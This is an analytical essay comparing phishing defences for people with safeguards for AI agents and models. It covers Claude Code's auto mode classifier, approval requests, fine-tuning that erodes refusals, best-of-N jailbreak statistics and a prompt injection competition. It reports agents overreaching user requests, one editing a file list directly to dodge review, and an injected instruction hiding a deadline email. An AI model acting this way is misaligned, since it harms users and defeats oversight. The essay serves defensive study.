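The setting was artificial too. Testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. People might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It did not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

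People did much better in Yan's (2026) independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help plan a trip budget. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. The figure rises to about 68% if we exclude one of the seven, a phone call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed.

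The session took about 11 minutes, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions warranted questioning, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention.

Approval requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

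In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate is partly reasonable. Still, people seem more willing to object to larger requests. Microsoft has argued for asking people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions, much as Chrome now limits its HTTP warnings.

A classifier does not get tired as people do, but it can still be consistently wrong. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. The classifier allowed most of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and blocked nearly a third of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues caution that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's figures for ordinary use, because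 they chose borderline cases on purpose.

### Forgetting without the passage of time

The German employees lost half of what they had gained from their phishing tutorial within four months. But a model's parameters stay the same until somebody changes them, so a model left alone for a year resists an old attack as well as it did at the start. It can lose that resistance through fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

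In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 100 harmless examples of general instructions and answers, then counted how many harmful requests the models answered. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers had given two versions extra training in refusing harmful requests. The last column shows the results when they made the fine-tuned model begin its answer with words such as "I'm sorry".

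| Extra safety training | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmless examples | With an apology as the first words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | Not given |
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 2.1% |

The models also lost some general ability. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% in the version without extra safety training, but the loss of safety was much larger.

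The models still retained some of what they had learned about harmful requests. Training on 10 safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. In another test, the researchers copied the safe model's last-layer activations, taken as it began an answer, into the fine-tuned model. This restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but that this representation no longer determines its answer.

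That resembles the Swiss employee who could list the rules for spotting phishing and still fell for all three emails. But the apology does more than a reminder would, because it supplies the start of the model's refusal. It would probably also make the model refuse many harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues tested only two families of fairly small models, so the largest models may behave differently. Other research has found the same problem elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a case in which training Llama 2 on primary-school mathematics weakened its safety. It also warns that harmless data can serve as an attack. A company that screens customers' fine-tuning data only for harmful content would let such data through.

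Developers can give a model something like a booster. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of safety as an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. Their most successful method keeps a store of harmful requests, together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, the method minimises this quantity:

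E [ error on the new task ] + λ · E [ ‖f(x) − z‖² ]

The first average is over the customer's examples, and the second is over the stored requests. For a stored request x, f(x) is the list of scores the model gives now, and z is the list the safe model gave. The second term grows as the two lists move apart, and λ sets how much that term counts relative to learning the new task. In tests on three families of small models, this method kept attack success lower than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the models still learned the new task.

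People need boosters on a schedule because they forget over time. A model needs its booster during fine-tuning, and developers need to retest the model after every change to its parameters, however recent the last test was. More training is not always better for either people or models. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples made a model refuse harmless requests, just as some inoculation lessons seem to make people doubt true news.

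Developers can also limit how much fine-tuning changes a model, which nobody can do for a person learning a new job. When Guo and colleagues used a method that restricts changes to the parameters, Llama answered 2.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples, but 44.8% after training on 5,000.

### Different people and identical copies

People differ in what tempts them, so a single lure rarely works on everyone. In the hospital trial, no email fooled more than about 31% of the staff. But millions of users may be talking to copies of the same AI model, and an attack that works on one copy should work about equally well on the others if they have the same instructions and safeguards.

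A jailbreak has the same chance of success on every copy of a model, but because models generate text partly at random, one that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore distinguishes attacks that succeed at least once in a series of attempts from those that succeed every time.

An attacker can also practise on a model, because it normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier attempts. A person who receives ten phishing emails in a day is likely to become suspicious and may alert her colleagues. The company that runs the model may, however, notice the repeated attempts and block the attacker's account.

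Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how quickly repeated attempts pay off. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of getting past the model on any one attempt. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that succeed at least once is roughly:

1 − C · N^(−α)

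Both C and α depend on how the attacker's chance of success varies between requests. A small α means the model almost always refuses many requests, so the attacker gains more slowly from extra attempts.

The table shows how much this variation matters. In all three rows, 9% of first attempts succeed. The middle row uses values from one of the researchers' simulations.

| How the chances vary between requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
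|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has the same chance | 9% | 61% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Chances vary widely (α = 0.4) | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| One request in 11 always succeeds, the rest never do | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The ranking of real attacks can even change with the number of attempts. One method that Feng and colleagues tried on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Their formula also assumes that attempts do not influence one another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that success over repeated attempts would follow a different curve for near-copies of one prompt, fresh variations and attacks adjusted after each failure.

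*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in step with attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

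Some strategies worked across different companies' models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so switching to another model may not help. Other attacks did not transfer, including 95 that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models. The contest was also easier than a real attack, because participants could read the conversation and knew which action to trigger.

Identical copies also help defenders. A company that fixes a weakness can protect every user of its model at once, whereas the hospital would have had to teach nearly 20,000 employees one by one. Testing is also easier, because researchers can run the same attack on the same model thousands of times, with and without a safeguard, and the tests don't change the model. An employee who has failed one simulated phishing email may treat the next one differently.

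### Advising a victim and blocking an attacker

A phishing warning leaves the choice to the person whose password is at risk. This makes sense because she wants to be safe and may have information that the browser lacks.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Feng and colleagues call the model the "victim", as is usual in this research, but if it gives someone instructions for a weapon, the people harmed are outside the conversation. Warning the attacker that his request is dangerous would achieve nothing, since he already knows, so a filter blocks the answer instead. The argument that users should have a "continue" button out of respect for their autonomy doesn't apply here, because the button would let the attacker decide.

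In prompt injection, the attacker deceives the agent but harms its user, who may never find out. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction makes it mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A warning could help the user only if it appeared before the agent acted.

For one group in Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first. It let 8 go ahead and asked the user about the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the request. Users approved those 7 actions 46% of the time. Blocking all 10 instead would have stopped every unrequested action, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the task required.

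The approval request was a weak form of advice because it described each action neutrally and did not warn against it. A clear warning might have stopped more of the actions. Not every approval was a mistake, however. Some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered to buy. When people judged every action themselves, 12 of 34 let the assistant read their bank transactions. The model made one decision about each action for everybody, so it could not allow for such differences.

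People in a third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Yan recruited some of this group later, and people saw only the requests their own rules allowed, so it is unclear whether setting rules made them more permissive. But setting rules in advance did not remove the need for good decisions in the moment.

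Auto mode advises Claude and can also block its actions. When it warns of a possible prompt injection, Claude is free to decide what to do, but the classifier can still block the action Claude chooses. If it does, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user how to proceed. For some actions, such as sending confidential data outside the company, the user's permission is not enough, and she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

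### When the guard is also a trained model

Some run-time safeguards are themselves products of training, so the two categories overlap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the auto mode classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so how well it works at run time depends on that model's training. The same is true of the models that Chrome uses to recognise phishing pages. The distinction is still useful if it refers to the model or person being protected, since training Chrome's detector does not teach the user to recognise phishing.

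This kind of guard can make errors of judgement. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about 9 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Some shoppers made a similar mistake when they saw a browser warning but ignored it because they trusted Amazon.

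The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. So although it doesn't get tired, earlier events in a session can still affect its decisions.

### What carries over from people to models

Every warning system misses some attacks, and some attacks never pass through it. Auto mode did not check edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can normally undo them. But in the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues set, more than a third of the agent's actions were such edits. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it changed the list of files directly, without any review. Similarly, a browser's warning system cannot detect fraud carried out by telephone.

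Other attacks get past the check because they look ordinary. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on Anthropic's study in August 2026, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he doubts that any version of it could stop an attack in which a software package's setup instructions for the agent include downloading a second, malicious package before running tests. He also wants more independent evidence.

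Warnings for both people and AI models also have to balance false alarms against missed dangers. The first stage of auto mode's classifier is fast and errs toward blocking. According to Anthropic, it would by itself block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of the 52 overreaching ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through about one more dangerous action.

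After a false alarm, however, Claude usually just tries another way, while a person who received 850 needless warnings would soon stop reading them. An AI system can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a person can, as long as it doesn't pass them on to the user.

Attackers adapt to whichever defence they face. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes training a model to attack its other models. On one set of prompt injection tasks, this attacker succeeded more often than human experts had. It also succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against newer ones, so old training can become inadequate even if the model forgets nothing. Dziemian and colleagues cite attacks that defeated defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Attackers may also target the human reviewer. Google DeepMind expects some to wear people down with approval requests or to hide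 a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

Layers of defence still work best together when they fail in different cases. Anthropic's study of testers shows how little a second layer can add when both fail in the same cases. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have blocked about 16. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some commands may have looked harmless to both. People might catch more if they reviewed only a few commands a day.

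Designers can make layers more independent by giving them different information. Like the best classifier in the Gemini tests, the classifier in auto mode does not receive the outside text that may have deceived the agent. It also does not receive the agent's explanations of its actions, so the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved.
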